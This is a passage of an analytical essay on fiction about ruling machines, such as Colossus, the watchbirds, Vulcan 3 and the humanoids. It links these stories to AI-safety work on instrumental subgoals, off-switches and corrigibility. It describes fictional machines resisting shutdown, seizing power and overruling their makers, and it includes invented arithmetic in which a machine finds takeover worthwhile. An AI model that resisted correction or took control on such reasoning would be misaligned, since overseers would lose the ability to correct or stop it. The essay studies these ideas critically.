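| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Serve and obey people, and guard them from harm | Sledge, the inventor | Takes over all work, forbids all risk, operates on the brains of people who resist | The machines win |
| *Watchbird* (1953) | Stop murder | The US President and Congress | Widens "murder" until it covers surgery, ploughing and turning off a radio | New machines hunt the watchbirds and are about to hunt everything else |
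| *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960 novel) | Decide world policy and keep the peace | The nations, through the Lisbon Laws | Governs through Unity, then kills with its hammers | Rebels destroy it |
| *Alphaville* (1965) | Run a city by logic | Professor von Braun, its designer; the film shows no formal handover | Bans emotion and has people killed for showing it | A secret agent shoots the professor, and the computer fails |
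| *Colossus* (1966 novel, 1970 film) | Defend the country and prevent war | The President | Joins Guardian and rules by nuclear threat | Colossus rules |
| *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) | Whatever computers do better than people | Society at large, a step at a time | Runs everything, then reproduces without human help | Computers rule, and most people have died in a breakdown |
| "The Return of the Archons" (1967) | Preserve "the Body", a whole society | Landru, a leader dead for thousands of years | Controls people's minds | An argument makes it destroy itself |
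| *This Perfect Day* (1970) | Keep everyone healthy, helpful and content | The founders of a world state, who still secretly direct it | Drugs everyone and plans their lives | A rebel blows it up |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Plan a nuclear war and, later, launch the missiles | The US government | Mistakes a game for its real task and tries to launch | It learns that nobody can win, and stops |

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) portrays machine rule as benign. Four Machines run the world's economy and make small deliberate errors to weaken their opponents, leaving humanity better off but no longer in charge.

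Each machine in these works is built for a purpose, and none starts out as an enemy. Usually a government or many customers then accept it. Few of the plots depend on a machine becoming conscious. Sheckley's hero, Gelsen, manufactures watchbirds, flying devices that stun people who are about to commit murder. When he worries about their learning circuits, his chief engineer, Macintyre, teases him for fearing that the machines will wake up and decide to rule the world. Macintyre is right that the watchbirds aren't conscious, but they still cause a famine. Dick, by contrast, made Vulcan 3 almost a living thing.

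Dick's main addition to the common plot is the struggle over information. No other machine in the table depends on one official for its facts or has an older model conspiring against it. His hammers are less original and resemble the watchbirds. *Watchbird* reached the newsstands either shortly before Dick's agent received the magazine story or a year before, depending on which record is right. Dick's story "The Defenders", about robots that trick people into staying underground until they are fit for peace, appeared in *Galaxy* the month before *Watchbird*. He probably saw Sheckley's story, though that doesn't prove he borrowed from it.

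Jones adds a second computer to the machine-ruler story. Colossus joins with its natural partner, the enemy's machine, so the rivalry that was supposed to keep each side safe gives the two computers a joint monopoly of force. Jones also adds nuclear blackmail. The computer in *WarGames* has missiles too, but it never uses them to bargain.

### Consent and force

Williamson's machines take over a planet through a sales campaign. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers, finds a new shop full of small black "humanoids", all controlled by one brain on the distant planet Wing IV. They offer every household a free trial and ask owners to sign their property over to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for service.

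By the next evening Underhill is close to ruin. One of his three salesmen has quit because his new humanoid told him he need not work. A customer wants a refund on the android she bought a week earlier. The bank, where the Institute has just made a very large deposit, won't lend him any more and wants its money back. A humanoid has already told him, hardly as a threat, that he has no choice about giving up his business. The others have each accepted a bargain that was good for them, and together those bargains have left Underhill with no means to resist. The humanoids' way of taking over is very close to that of the governing machine Dubarle described seventeen months later, which would not need violence either.

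The humanoids turn to force afterwards. They act under a "Prime Directive", which the shop sign gives as "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They start to help the police, and one of them tells Underhill that no police force will be necessary once they have every human being under complete supervision. They consider driving, and nearly everything else, too dangerous for people. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a notice of a later edition, describes the result as a ban on anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

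Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. Sixty years earlier his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet, and in remorse he built machines to look after people and made sure that nobody could misuse them. Forbin left Colossus without an off switch for much the same reason, and both precautions also shut out the inventor. Sledge and Underhill try to destroy the brain on Wing IV with a beam, but they fail. Humanoid surgeons then operate on Sledge, who comes back with no memory of his past and says that he is happy. Underhill goes home to sit with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

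Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the Prime Directive of Williamson's humanoids with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and finds the same basic points in both. But Asimov ranks his laws, so a robot must obey a human order unless obeying would harm someone. Williamson's directive does not rank its duties and lists obedience before protection, which is presumably why customers accept it. In practice the humanoids always put protection first, and customers learn this only after they have signed.

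Williamson later traced the story's feeling to his childhood. In a 1991 interview he recalled that his parents had kept him in a crib on a remote Mexican ranch, out of reach of its dangers, and that he could not hate them for it because he loved them. He had also been thinking about the bomb and wondering whether well-meant inventions might turn out disastrously. When he expanded the story into the novel *The Humanoids* (1949), his editor, John W. Campbell, wanted people to find psychic powers to fight back with. Kirkus Reviews calls the novel more hopeful than the story. The novel also has a different inventor, Warren Mansfield.

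In Alfvén's book, computers take over without force. The narrator, a computer writing history long after the events, treats humans as a stage that evolution had to pass through before computers could exist. Rhizome, an arts organisation, quotes the narrator's description of this route as "a lengthy, troublesome detour". A historian of technology at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, who sought money for a new edition through the funding site Manifund (2024), stresses that the people in the book willingly hand over one task after another because computers do each one better. The systems grow so complicated that nobody can maintain them, and society breaks down. The machines that emerge no longer have any use for people, but do not need to exterminate them.

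The narrator approves of all this, but Alfvén probably didn't. Rhizome reports that the Swedish artist Anna Lundh finds ambivalence in the book. According to the Manifund proposal, Alfvén intended it as a bedtime story for children, but it started a debate among politicians and intellectuals. He won the Nobel Prize in physics four years after the book appeared. The composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl planned an opera based on it but died before he could finish, and KTH staged one in 2022.

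The Manifund proposal claims that Alfvén's book was among the first to imagine one machine running the whole of society. E. M. Forster had already done so in "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people grow feeble in underground rooms that a single Machine supplies with everything, until it fails and they die. The proposal also contrasts Alfvén's book with stories of "computer uprising", and gives *Vulcan's Hammer* as an example. This is unfair to Dick, because Vulcan 3 holds office legally from the start and the people who rise up are the Healers.

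American publishers seem to have found Alfvén's quiet ending hard to sell. Award Books renamed the book *The End of Man?* for its 1969 paperback. Schlock Value's *The End of Man?* (2013) reproduces the cover copy, which promises a "nightmare battle" between the last humans and the Big Computer, but the historian describes no such battle. The blurb writer evidently assumed that a story about a ruling computer must end in a fight.

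Colossus tells Forbin that people will come to love it, and it leaves this to time. Several of the other rulers alter their subjects instead. The humanoids use surgery, Levin's computer uses monthly drug treatments, and Landru's machine absorbs people into the Body. Nearly everyone in these stories consents, but only because the ruler has altered them, so their contentment doesn't show whether they would have agreed beforehand. Colossus is respectable by comparison because it leaves Forbin free to say "Never!", even though it will kill his colleagues in front of him.

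### How the watchbirds widen their orders

Most of these stories jump from a reasonable mandate to an unbearable result. Sheckley's *Watchbird* shows the steps in between, which makes it the most useful for understanding how one leads to the other.

Scientists have discovered that most murderers give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions shortly before they kill. A watchbird detects these and knocks the person down with an electric shock. But some killers give off no such signs, so a bird with fixed instructions would stop only about 70 per cent of murders. The manufacturers therefore add learning circuits, which let the birds discover new forms of murder and share what they learn over a network.

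Macintyre explains that the engineers have built the birds to stop living organisms from committing murder, defined as an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats "or otherwise" stops the functions of another. The birds can detect most murderers by their chemical and electrical signs, and those who show no signs by applying the definition to what they see. Macintyre thinks this is foolproof.

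At first the watchbirds work. Violent crime falls by half and then by half again, and one bird stops a hired killer who feels nothing as he takes aim. Then a bird knocks out a man in a slaughterhouse. Others protect a condemned prisoner from the electric chair, a horse from the whip and a deer from a hunter. One kills an old man with a shock as he tries to swat a fly. A surgeon's patient dies because a bird won't let him operate. A driver can't switch off his engine because the birds treat a running car as alive, since it is made of metal and moves as they do. Finally the birds stop people from ploughing in order to protect the Earth itself.

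All of these cases fit the engineers' definition. The engineers never specified that killing a fish is different from killing a person, because they thought it too obvious to mention. Gelsen sees that to write down the exceptions, they would have to know exactly what murder is and why it is wrong, and that people who knew this would hardly need watchbirds.

A second fault is that the birds may kill if milder methods fail, and they judge failure by the number of murders. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city had 100 murders a year and the birds cut them to 25. If they then start to count the killing of fish, flies and cabbages as murder, they will record many thousands. The increase comes from the changed definition, but the birds take it as proof that shocks are too gentle and start to kill. Meanwhile, as they are busy guarding spiders and cars, ordinary homicide rises 50 per cent above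 its earlier level.

Watchbirds have no central control, but each one returns to the factory once a week for repairs, and the engineers plan to turn them off there one by one. The recall fails when one manufacturer has shut down about a quarter of his birds. The others, comparing reports over the network, notice that birds stop functioning at the factory. They conclude that they are living organisms and that someone is murdering them, and they stop coming back. They do this because their order to preserve life now covers themselves and overrides the order to return for repairs, not because they wish to survive in the ordinary sense. Even if nobody has tampered with it, a switch that works on one machine at a time is a poor safeguard when the other machines can observe its use and learn from it.

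Gelsen accepts the birds because the argument for them is respectable. The government's representative tells him that restricting them on philosophical grounds would be unfair to the innocent people whom murderers kill every year. But birds with fixed instructions, which could not learn, would have saved most of the same lives. Gelsen himself had testified that this simpler model would not be fully efficient, and all of the trouble comes from the attempt to save the remaining 30 per cent.

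### Machines with people behind them

In *This Perfect Day*, a human secretly rules the world through a computer called UniComp, or Uni. Uni decides where people live, what work they do and whether they may have children. Its monthly treatments keep them docile, and it arranges for them to die at about 62. Tourists visit a display of Uni's memory banks, but the working ones are deeper underground. The hero, Chip, dodges some of his treatments, escapes to an island of other runaways and returns with a small group to blow Uni up.

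One of his companions leads the group into a trap. Deep below the display, a community of programmers lives in luxury, free of the drugs, and gives Uni its instructions. Their leader is Wei, one of the founders of the world state, who has lived for two centuries because surgeons keep giving him younger bodies. The programmers deliberately left the islands and the way in open so that they could recruit rebels clever enough to get that far. Chip pretends to join them, waits months for the next group to arrive, and uses their explosives against Uni.

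Levin's *This Perfect Day* does not depict an AI takeover in the sense that *Colossus* does, because people control the computer. It depicts the danger Wiener saw, that some people would use the machine to control everyone else. Chip's discovery of this changes the aim of resistance. Forbin has only the computer to overthrow, but if Chip destroyed only the computer, he would still face Wei and his colleagues, who know how to build another. He kills Wei before the explosion that destroys the computer.

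In *Vulcan's Hammer*, Dill comes fairly close to being a hidden ruler himself, since for years he decides what Vulcan 3 may know. But unlike the programmers, who can change Uni's instructions whenever they like, Dill can only withhold facts, and Vulcan 3 finds another way to get them.

In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), the city of Alphaville is governed by Alpha 60, a computer with a rasping voice that has outlawed love, grief and poetry. The authorities execute people at a swimming pool, including a man who wept when his wife died. The "Bible" in every hotel room is a dictionary, which officials keep replacing with editions that omit more words. The secret agent Lemmy Caution has come to bring back or kill Professor von Braun, who built the computer and shares its views, which makes the two hard to separate. Godard used no special sets and filmed at night in the new glass and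 concrete buildings of Paris, so the computer's city looks like Paris in 1965.

### Defeat by argument

In *Alphaville*, before Caution shoots Professor von Braun, he gives the computer Alpha 60 a riddle about something that never changes by day or night, whose past represents its future, and which moves in a straight line yet comes full circle. He says that if the computer solves it, it will become like him and so destroy itself. The film never gives the answer. Soon the city's lights fail and its citizens stagger along the walls, but von Braun is dead by then, so it isn't clear whether the riddle or his death destroyed the computer.

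In Star Trek, a computer called Landru rules the planet Beta III. The starship Enterprise goes there a hundred years after a ship called the Archon disappeared at the planet. The people are placid and dull except during a periodic riot called the Festival, which TrekCore's *The Return of the Archons* describes as their only outlet. Robed Lawgivers enforce Landru's will, and anyone who resists becomes part of "the Body" or dies. The original Landru was a man who led his people out of a ruinous war about six thousand years earlier and built the computer before he died to keep them at peace.

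Captain Kirk decides to switch off the computer, Landru. According to the science fiction magazine Reactor, his science officer, Spock, reminds him that this would break the Prime Directive, Starfleet's rule against interfering with other cultures. Kirk answers that the rule protects living cultures and that this one has stagnated. Eruditorum Press' *You Will Be Assimilated* points out that the episode sets Starfleet's directive against Landru's own, to preserve the Body at all costs. Williamson's humanoids had also called their orders the Prime Directive, twenty years before.

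Kirk and Spock then defeat the computer with its own directive, which is to work for the good of the Body and destroy whatever harms it. Kirk argues that the Body is dying, because a society without creativity is not alive. He says the computer harms the Body by suppressing creativity, so it must destroy itself. Smoke pours out of the computer and it stops.

Kirk's conclusion follows only if the machine accepts that a body without creativity is dead. For six thousand years it has believed that peace and order were enough for the Body's good, and Kirk offers no evidence for his own view except conviction. Even if the machine agreed with him, it would have a better remedy than suicide, since it could serve the Body at once by loosening its control and letting people think for themselves. Perhaps the computer falls for the argument because it has absorbed everybody who might have argued with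 it, and so has no practice in answering objections.

Forbin also tries arguing, but Colossus has answers ready. The watchbirds constantly revise their definitions, but they can't respond to arguments because they learn only from what they observe and from one another.

*WarGames* has the most careful version of the argument for handing control to a machine. In a drill, 22 per cent of American missile crews fail to launch. An engineer named McKittrick persuades the government to remove the crews from the silos and connect the launchers to the WOPR, a computer that has spent years simulating wars. His reasoning is the same as the President's in *Colossus* and has the same weakness, since the threat of retaliation from 78 per cent of the silos would deter an enemy almost as well as the threat of retaliation from all of them.

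David Lightman, a teenager looking for new video games, dials into the WOPR by telephone and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. He hangs up, but the computer keeps playing and fills the screens at the air defence command with Soviet missiles that don't exist. Lightman and the computer's designer, Stephen Falken, persuade the general in charge to wait and see whether the missiles hit, and none do. The WOPR then tries to work out the launch codes so it can finish the game with real missiles. Lightman sets it to play noughts and crosses against itself. After many draws, it runs through all its war plans, finds no winner in any of them, and stops.

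Unlike Landru's computer, the WOPR works out its conclusion on its own by playing games to the end. But that conclusion depends on how Falken defined winning. Noughts and crosses between careful players ends in a draw because neither can force a win, and a draw leaves them level. In a nuclear war, both sides can lose, but by different amounts. If one country had 60 million dead and the other 100 million, a computer told to finish with fewer losses than its opponent would record a victory and go on looking for the launch codes. Herman Kahn spent much of *On Thermonuclear War* arguing that such differences matter.

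A machine that has learned that nuclear war is useless can still be dangerous. Colossus starts from the same conclusion as the WOPR, and it rules the world by threatening a war that neither side could win. The WOPR's game only lets it launch or not launch. If it could have made demands first, it might have found a third option.

### Violence, and machines that nobody defeats

Dick's rebels and Levin's Chip both succeed with explosives and inside help. Father Fields and Barris are helped by the movement that Vulcan 2 founded, and Chip gets close to Uni only because its masters invite him in. Sledge knows more about his machines than anyone alive but fails because he has only one weapon and the brain he wants to hit is on another planet.

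The machine keeps control in Williamson's and Alfvén's fiction and in Jones's first novel, but Sargent's film is the only one of the four screen works in which the machine ruler survives. That film took about $309,000 at the box office against a budget of $2 million, while *WarGames*, in which everyone survives, earned roughly $80 million in North American cinemas alone. The two films were released thirteen years apart and differ in many other ways, including the likeable teenager in *WarGames*, but the comparison would have given studios little encouragement to make films in which the machine wins.

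Sheckley's ending belongs in neither group. Without repairs the watchbirds will wear out in six months to a year, and Gelsen proposes to let them. The government refuses because the harvest is failing and people would starve first. Its representative adds that anyone who doesn't cooperate is committing treason. The engineers build Hawks, faster and better armoured machines that can also learn, and whose only function is to hunt watchbirds. Macintyre had offered to design a circuit to restrict what the machines could learn, but there is no time to put one into the Hawks. They bring down 72 watchbirds one day and 50 the next, as the birds learn to take cover. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and Macintyre has no answer. By then a Hawk has noticed other kinds of living organism.

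## Whether the machines follow their orders literally

Readers of "Watchbird" know exactly how Sheckley's engineers defined murder, so they can follow each step as the definition widens. Jones, Sargent and Dick reveal much less about the instructions inside Colossus and Vulcan 3, and commentators disagree about why these computers turn on the humans they serve. Some think the machine does what its makers told it to do, and that the makers chose their words badly. Others think it stops serving them and starts to want things for itself.

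Better wording can fix a badly stated order, but it won't help against a machine that has stopped following orders, and it may not help against one that carries out a sensible order by seizing power.

*Literal goal pursuit* means carrying out a goal as stated, even when the result is not what the people who stated it wanted. A gardener told to "get rid of the weeds" who digs up the whole lawn is pursuing his goal literally. Getting a spade is an *instrumental subgoal*, a step towards his goal, as learning about Guardian was for Colossus. A gardener with sensible instructions also needs a spade, and if his neighbours keep all the spades locked up, he has some reason to break in.

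### Wiener and the monkey's paw

In 1954 Norbert Wiener thought computers too crude to take control of humanity by themselves. He was less sure by May 1960, when *Science* published his article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that improved at draughts by playing and could soon beat him. Wiener took this as evidence that a machine can go beyond the limits of its designer. He also pointed out that people can lose control of a machine by reacting too slowly, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver has seen it and braked.

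Wiener concluded that if people start a machine they cannot stop in time, "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. He compared the danger to old stories about magic, including "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, in which a couple use a dried paw that grants three wishes to ask for two hundred pounds. The next day a man from their son's factory tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the firm will pay them two hundred pounds in compensation. The paw has granted the wish as worded, but the couple did not specify that their son must not be harmed.

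He then applied the lesson to war. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear war, so a military machine would have to learn from war games, and it would learn to win by their scoring rules. Unless those rules included the country's survival, the machine might win by the rules even as the country was destroyed. Jones's novel, published six years later, has a military machine that people cannot stop and that acts too fast for them to intervene.

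Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He meant this to be reassuring, but a subsidiary intention is what writers on AI now call an instrumental subgoal. If the programmer intends to prevent war, and the machine calculates that it can do so only by ruling the world, ruling the world is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense. He could still say that people had put in everything that came out of the machine.

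### Why many goals lead to power

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to seek money, which would buy the computing power to play better. And it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a future version that cared less about chess would play less of it. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless the designers counteract them, not that the robot has instincts or fears death.

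In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have humane aims. He also argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental subgoals. He listed self-preservation, keeping the present goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He allowed for exceptions, since an agent that cares only about its goal will let itself be destroyed if that serves the goal better, for instance if another agent will carry on the work.

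Bostrom's exception offers a way to distinguish machines that value survival as a means from those that value it as an end. Colossus and Guardian merge readily, and neither tries to stay separate. This makes sense if each wants only to see its task done, because the merged system can do it better. Vulcan 2, by contrast, fears that Vulcan 3 will supersede it, although people built both to govern the same world. Vulcan 2 seems to mind being replaced, but it has other grounds for opposing its successor, so the test does not settle whether it values survival as an end.

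The argument from shared subgoals is weaker than popular versions suggest. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly picked desires would tend to choose. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep more options open later and preserve its present desires. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he thought his results gave only weak support to the fear of a catastrophe. But Colossus has a specific task, to stop other armed parties from fighting, and that is hard to do without some power over them.

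### What Colossus says about its purpose

Transcriptions of Colossus's world broadcast in the film differ on how it states its purpose. *Evil AI @ The Movies* has "My purpose was to prevent war. This goal has been attained." A recap on the fan site RetroZap has "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." The second version is probably closer to the soundtrack, and it makes a weaker claim. "My purpose" would be the machine's own goal, while "the object in constructing me" is its makers' goal, which a machine could report accurately without sharing. But Colossus adds that it will not permit war because war is "wasteful and pointless", so by this stage it does oppose war, for a reason it states as its own.

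The President in Jones's novel announces a different mandate, telling the world that a machine is now responsible for the defence of the nation. Kirkus Reviews called "Defense" the key word of his speech. Defending a country and preventing war usually require the same actions, but the destruction of Los Angeles by Colossus is an exception. A machine that had to defend the United States in any ordinary sense could not destroy the city, but one that had to prevent war could, if it expected the loss to stop people from taking back the missiles. The popular idea that Colossus follows its orders to the letter therefore holds only if the order was to prevent war.

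### Four explanations of Colossus

One explanation is that Colossus obeys a badly stated order. The film podcast The Next Reel heads its notes on the film "The Machine That Did Exactly What It Was Asked" and finds it frightening that the machine does not malfunction. The best support for this explanation is the start of the broadcast, where Colossus offers people either the peace of plenty or the peace of unburied death. A person who wanted peace would not accept the second as peace, but to a machine that counts only wars the two are equally good, since nobody fights in either.

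But Colossus does not seem to misunderstand people, and Sci-fi Interfaces' close reading of the film finds no moment when it does. When Forbin negotiates his nights with Markham, Colossus asks what he requires and notices that he answers with what he wants. *Evil AI @ The Movies* jokes that an evil computer needs this ability to see through "slippery" human language. A machine that can tell a wish from a need in a conversation about sex could surely work out that the President did not want to be ruled. Colossus also lets the saboteurs think they have succeeded, which requires a fairly good idea of what they believe.

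Another explanation is that Colossus understands its order well enough and takes power to carry it out. According to the magazine Strange Horizons, human beings in the film cause wars, so a computer that has to guarantee peace must be able to control them. Nearly everything Colossus does in the film fits this explanation. It demands the link because Guardian's missiles could start a war, and it kills Kuprin because he might help Forbin disarm it. It blows up the two silos to protect the threat on which its peace depends. Sci-fi Interfaces finds that Colossus improves its own reasoning and hardware, extends its control over people by killing some of them, and seeks control of weapons, all of which appear on the usual lists of instrumental subgoals. The site calls it puzzling that Forbin, an expert, has put no safeguards in place against any of this.

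The explanation also accounts for its severity. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, the Soviets said they were trying to restore the line while the missiles were in the air but could not do it in time. An official who wanted only obedience might have accepted that excuse, but a ruler who depends on threats has a reason to refuse it, because everyone who misses a later deadline will make the same claim.

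The trouble with this explanation is that it can fit almost any evidence. Colossus promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, which nobody asked it to do. Hungry people fight over food, so ending famine may serve peace. It also promises to extend itself into "more machines devoted to the wider fields of truth and knowledge", and knowledge is useful for nearly everything. The same explanation could account equally well for a Colossus that let people starve, on the grounds that weak people don't fight, so a Colossus that feeds them is not much evidence for it.

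SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* gives a third account, in which the machine "develops ambitions of its own" and ignores all commands. The best evidence for this is the promise about truth and knowledge, which Colossus says it will carry out once war is over. In the novel, Forbin worries as soon as the machine asks for anything, and viewers of the film often react the same way. But asking for a link shows initiative about means, and a machine can be inventive about means without changing its end. To show that Colossus had acquired an ambition of its own, Jones or Sargent would have had to have it choose that ambition over peace, and neither does.

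The nearest thing to such a choice is the *Mona Lisa* experiment in *The Fall of Colossus*, which the machine runs after it has abolished war. The experiment looks like curiosity, although a ruler who wants to predict people might do the same. The novel also has evidence on the other side. Sci-fi Interfaces, which discusses only the film, raises the possibility that Colossus would treat hostile aliens as part of its task and perhaps prepare defences against them. In Jones's sequel, it has done so. Jones published the sequel eight years after the first book, so it shows how he came to think of Colossus and not necessarily how he first conceived it.

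The last explanation is that Colossus knows what people meant and overrules them. It expects Forbin to object that people will lose their freedom, and it tells him that freedom is an illusion and that they will lose only their pride. It also predicts that people will accept its rule in time. Since Colossus anticipates the objection, it can expect that people would refuse its rule if asked, but it imposes that rule without asking them.

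Sci-fi Interfaces gives the most sympathetic account of why Colossus acts without consent. People do this for others when they judge that the others cannot look after themselves, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient or somebody drags a toddler away from a motorway. Colossus may see humanity in 1970 as the toddler. The site finds this understandable but faults Colossus for not using some of its enormous resources, as a decent guardian would, to show people what it foresees, lay out the alternatives and explain why it is sure. The comparison also holds only if Colossus can see further ahead than people can. Viewers have little proof of that, since they only hear Forbin describe the machine's discoveries.

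This last explanation is compatible with Colossus taking power as a means, because one concerns what the machine knows and the other what it is trying to do. Colossus can know that the President wanted both peace and self-government and still act only on the peace, if its makers gave it a reason to pursue only that. The film supports this combination better than the idea that the machine misunderstood its orders or developed new ambitions, although the promise about truth and knowledge keeps the last possibility open. Jones's novel leaves it more open, because Colossus argues with Forbin about its plans for improving mankind, while the President announced defence as its only purpose.

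### Vulcan 3 and survival

Literal obedience explains Vulcan 3 less well. Dick's 1960 novel attributes its killing to something like a living thing's drive to survive, which Vulcan 2 predicts in a passage that Kanjing He quotes. Vulcan 2 does not predict that its successor will misread its orders. If Vulcan 3 were a simpler Colossus, a dull-witted computer following its mandate, it might also conclude that the quickest way to keep order is to kill anyone who disturbs it.

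Omohundro's chess robot shows that a machine could resist destruction without being alive, so a survival drive doesn't rule out obedience. Vulcan 3 cannot decide policy if it is destroyed, so even a computer whose only goal was to govern well would fight the Healers. Dick's plot makes that goal very hard to separate from a drive to survive, because every enemy Vulcan 3 identifies threatens both the computer and the government.

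Dick never makes Vulcan 3 choose between good government and its own survival, so the novel doesn't settle which one motivates it. The directors could, for example, have voted unanimously to replace it with a better computer, as they had once replaced Vulcan 2. Vulcan 3 would have welcomed its replacement if it wanted good government, but not if it wanted to survive. However, if Vulcan 2 was right to call Vulcan 3 "in essence alive", then Vulcan 3 has goals that no law gave it, and the idea that the machine has its own aims fits Vulcan 3 better than Colossus.

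Kanjing He goes further and argues that Vulcan 3 departs from its purpose of keeping peace because it desires power. The article supports this with George Orwell's remark that power hunger is a natural instinct and needs no explanation. But Orwell was describing a view he did not accept. In his 1946 essay on the American writer James Burnham, he complains that Burnham seems to assume this and never asks why people want power. Omohundro and Bostrom give a reason, at least for machines, which is that power is useful for most purposes, and this may be enough to explain Vulcan 3. Barris tells Dill that "Vulcan 3 is taking over", but he is describing what the computer is doing and cannot know whether it enjoys doing so.

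Vulcan 2's assessment comes from the 1960 novel. Dick rebuilt the plot when he expanded the 1956 magazine story, so the assessment cannot show how he thought about the computer in the earlier version.

### Fifty years with and without the machine

*The HAL dilemma*, an October 2025 commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that writers on AI spend too much time on the difference between machines that obey and machines that rebel. Its examples are HAL, which kills a crew by following its mission, and Skynet, the military computer that rebels in the *Terminator* films. It argues that the results are equally destructive and that the deeper problem is that people are bad at saying precisely what they want. It compares an obedient machine to a genie that grants a wish for world peace by eliminating one side.

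Brookings offers no measurements for this, but we can test the idea on Colossus with simple arithmetic. If bad wording caused the takeover, a better goal should have prevented it. The numbers below are invented.

If the chance of nuclear war each year is again 1 per cent under human governments, and 0.01 per cent under the machine, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is 39.5 per cent under human rule (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 0.5 per cent under the machine (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰). A machine that counts only wars will take over, because its rule makes war about 79 times less likely. It will do so however many people it has to kill, as long as it does not have to start a war to kill them.

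This is literal goal pursuit, but the obvious correction, making the machine value every human life, including the lives of the people it shoots, would not stop it from taking over. If a nuclear war kills 500 million people, and we ignore the possibility of a second one, the expected death toll is 0.395 × 500 million, or about 197.5 million, under human rule and about 2.5 million under machine rule. If the machine also kills 10,000 people to make the rest obey, somewhat more than the "thousands" in the film, its total rises only to about 2.51 million.

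Improving human government does not help much either. With these figures, the machine's 10,000 killings would outweigh the benefit of its rule only if people reduced their own yearly risk of war to about 0.01004 per cent, against the machine's 0.01 per cent. Treaties, hotlines and better radar might cut the risk by a factor of ten or even fifty, but the machine's rule would still be better by this calculation.

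Sci-fi Interfaces reaches a similar conclusion from the history of war deaths. It estimates that wars have killed between 150 million and a billion people, and remarks that a machine that thinks in numbers would consider a million deaths well worth it to prevent another billion. The site adds that Colossus shows no sign of being able to question its goal. By the site's own argument, that ability would make no difference, since any utilitarian reasoning about the goal would support what the machine does.

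Rewording the peace goal would not have saved the President, because he left out any objection to the takeover itself. Whether he had asked Colossus to prevent war, to minimise deaths from war, or to minimise deaths from all causes, a capable machine would have had a reason to take over.

### What could change the machine's choice

The simplest objection to add to the machine's calculation is the value of self-government. With the figures above, ruling saves about 195 million lives, so the machine will hold off only if it treats 50 years of human self-government as worth more than that. About 3.4 billion people were alive in 1966, so they would have to be willing, on average, to accept a 5.7 per cent chance of death to avoid living under the machine. Some people certainly would, and revolutionaries have accepted much worse odds, but many others probably would not.

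A machine could also misjudge the value of self-government without misunderstanding anyone. Colossus says people lose only "the emotion of pride", so it values self-government at close to zero. It also expects people to love it eventually. If it consulted those later people instead of the ones alive in 1970, it might find that nobody missed self-government, much as Landru's subjects are contented in "The Return of the Archons". The designers would have to specify whose opinion counts, and at what time.

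Another approach is to forbid the machine to seize power, whatever the totals. Such a rule would hold even against 195 million lives, because the machine would not weigh one against the other. The film President's clause about threats was meant to work in a similar way, but it let the machine decide what counted as a threat. A stronger rule would forbid the machine to make any demand of a government, or to use the missiles except in response to an attack that had already begun. The designers would still have to define "attack" and "demand" in terms that a learning machine could not stretch, which Sheckley's engineers failed to do for "murder".

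The third approach is to build a machine that is unsure what people want and lets them correct it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, worked out when this is rational in "The Off-Switch Game" (2016). A robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to a human, *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero either way.

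If the human knows the value of *U* and chooses sensibly, he will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of *U* with negative values counted as zero, which the paper writes as the expected value of max(*U*, 0). Acting at once is worth the plain average of *U*. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

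Suppose Colossus believes there is a 90 per cent chance that people would be better off under its rule, in which case its rule is worth 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it has misunderstood what they care about, in which case its rule is worth −300. Taking over is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60. Proposing its rule and accepting the answer is worth 90, because people would refuse in the bad case. A Colossus with this much doubt should therefore ask. When the two governments cut the line to Guardian, it should treat the decision as evidence of what they want and leave the line cut.

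The result holds only if the machine is unsure that its plan is good and thinks people judge plans fairly well, and Colossus meets neither condition. It is certain that its rule is good, so taking over is worth 100 and asking is worth 100 multiplied by the chance that people say yes, which cannot be more than 100. In the example, asking is better only if people would wrongly refuse a good plan less than a third of the time, since 90 × ⅔ is 60. The President appointed Colossus because he thought people decide badly about war. Colossus agrees, calling man his own worst enemy in the broadcast, so it has little reason to let the President overrule it.

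In "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018), Ryan Carey, then an AI safety researcher, showed that even a robot designed to be uncertain about what people want can stop deferring to them if its designers have made a mistake about the range of things people might want. As it learns, it may become falsely confident and ignore the off switch. A machine therefore needs both doubt about its mandate and a willingness to accept correction that remains after the doubt is gone. It also needs a working off switch, which Forbin deliberately left out.

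### Language models and the score

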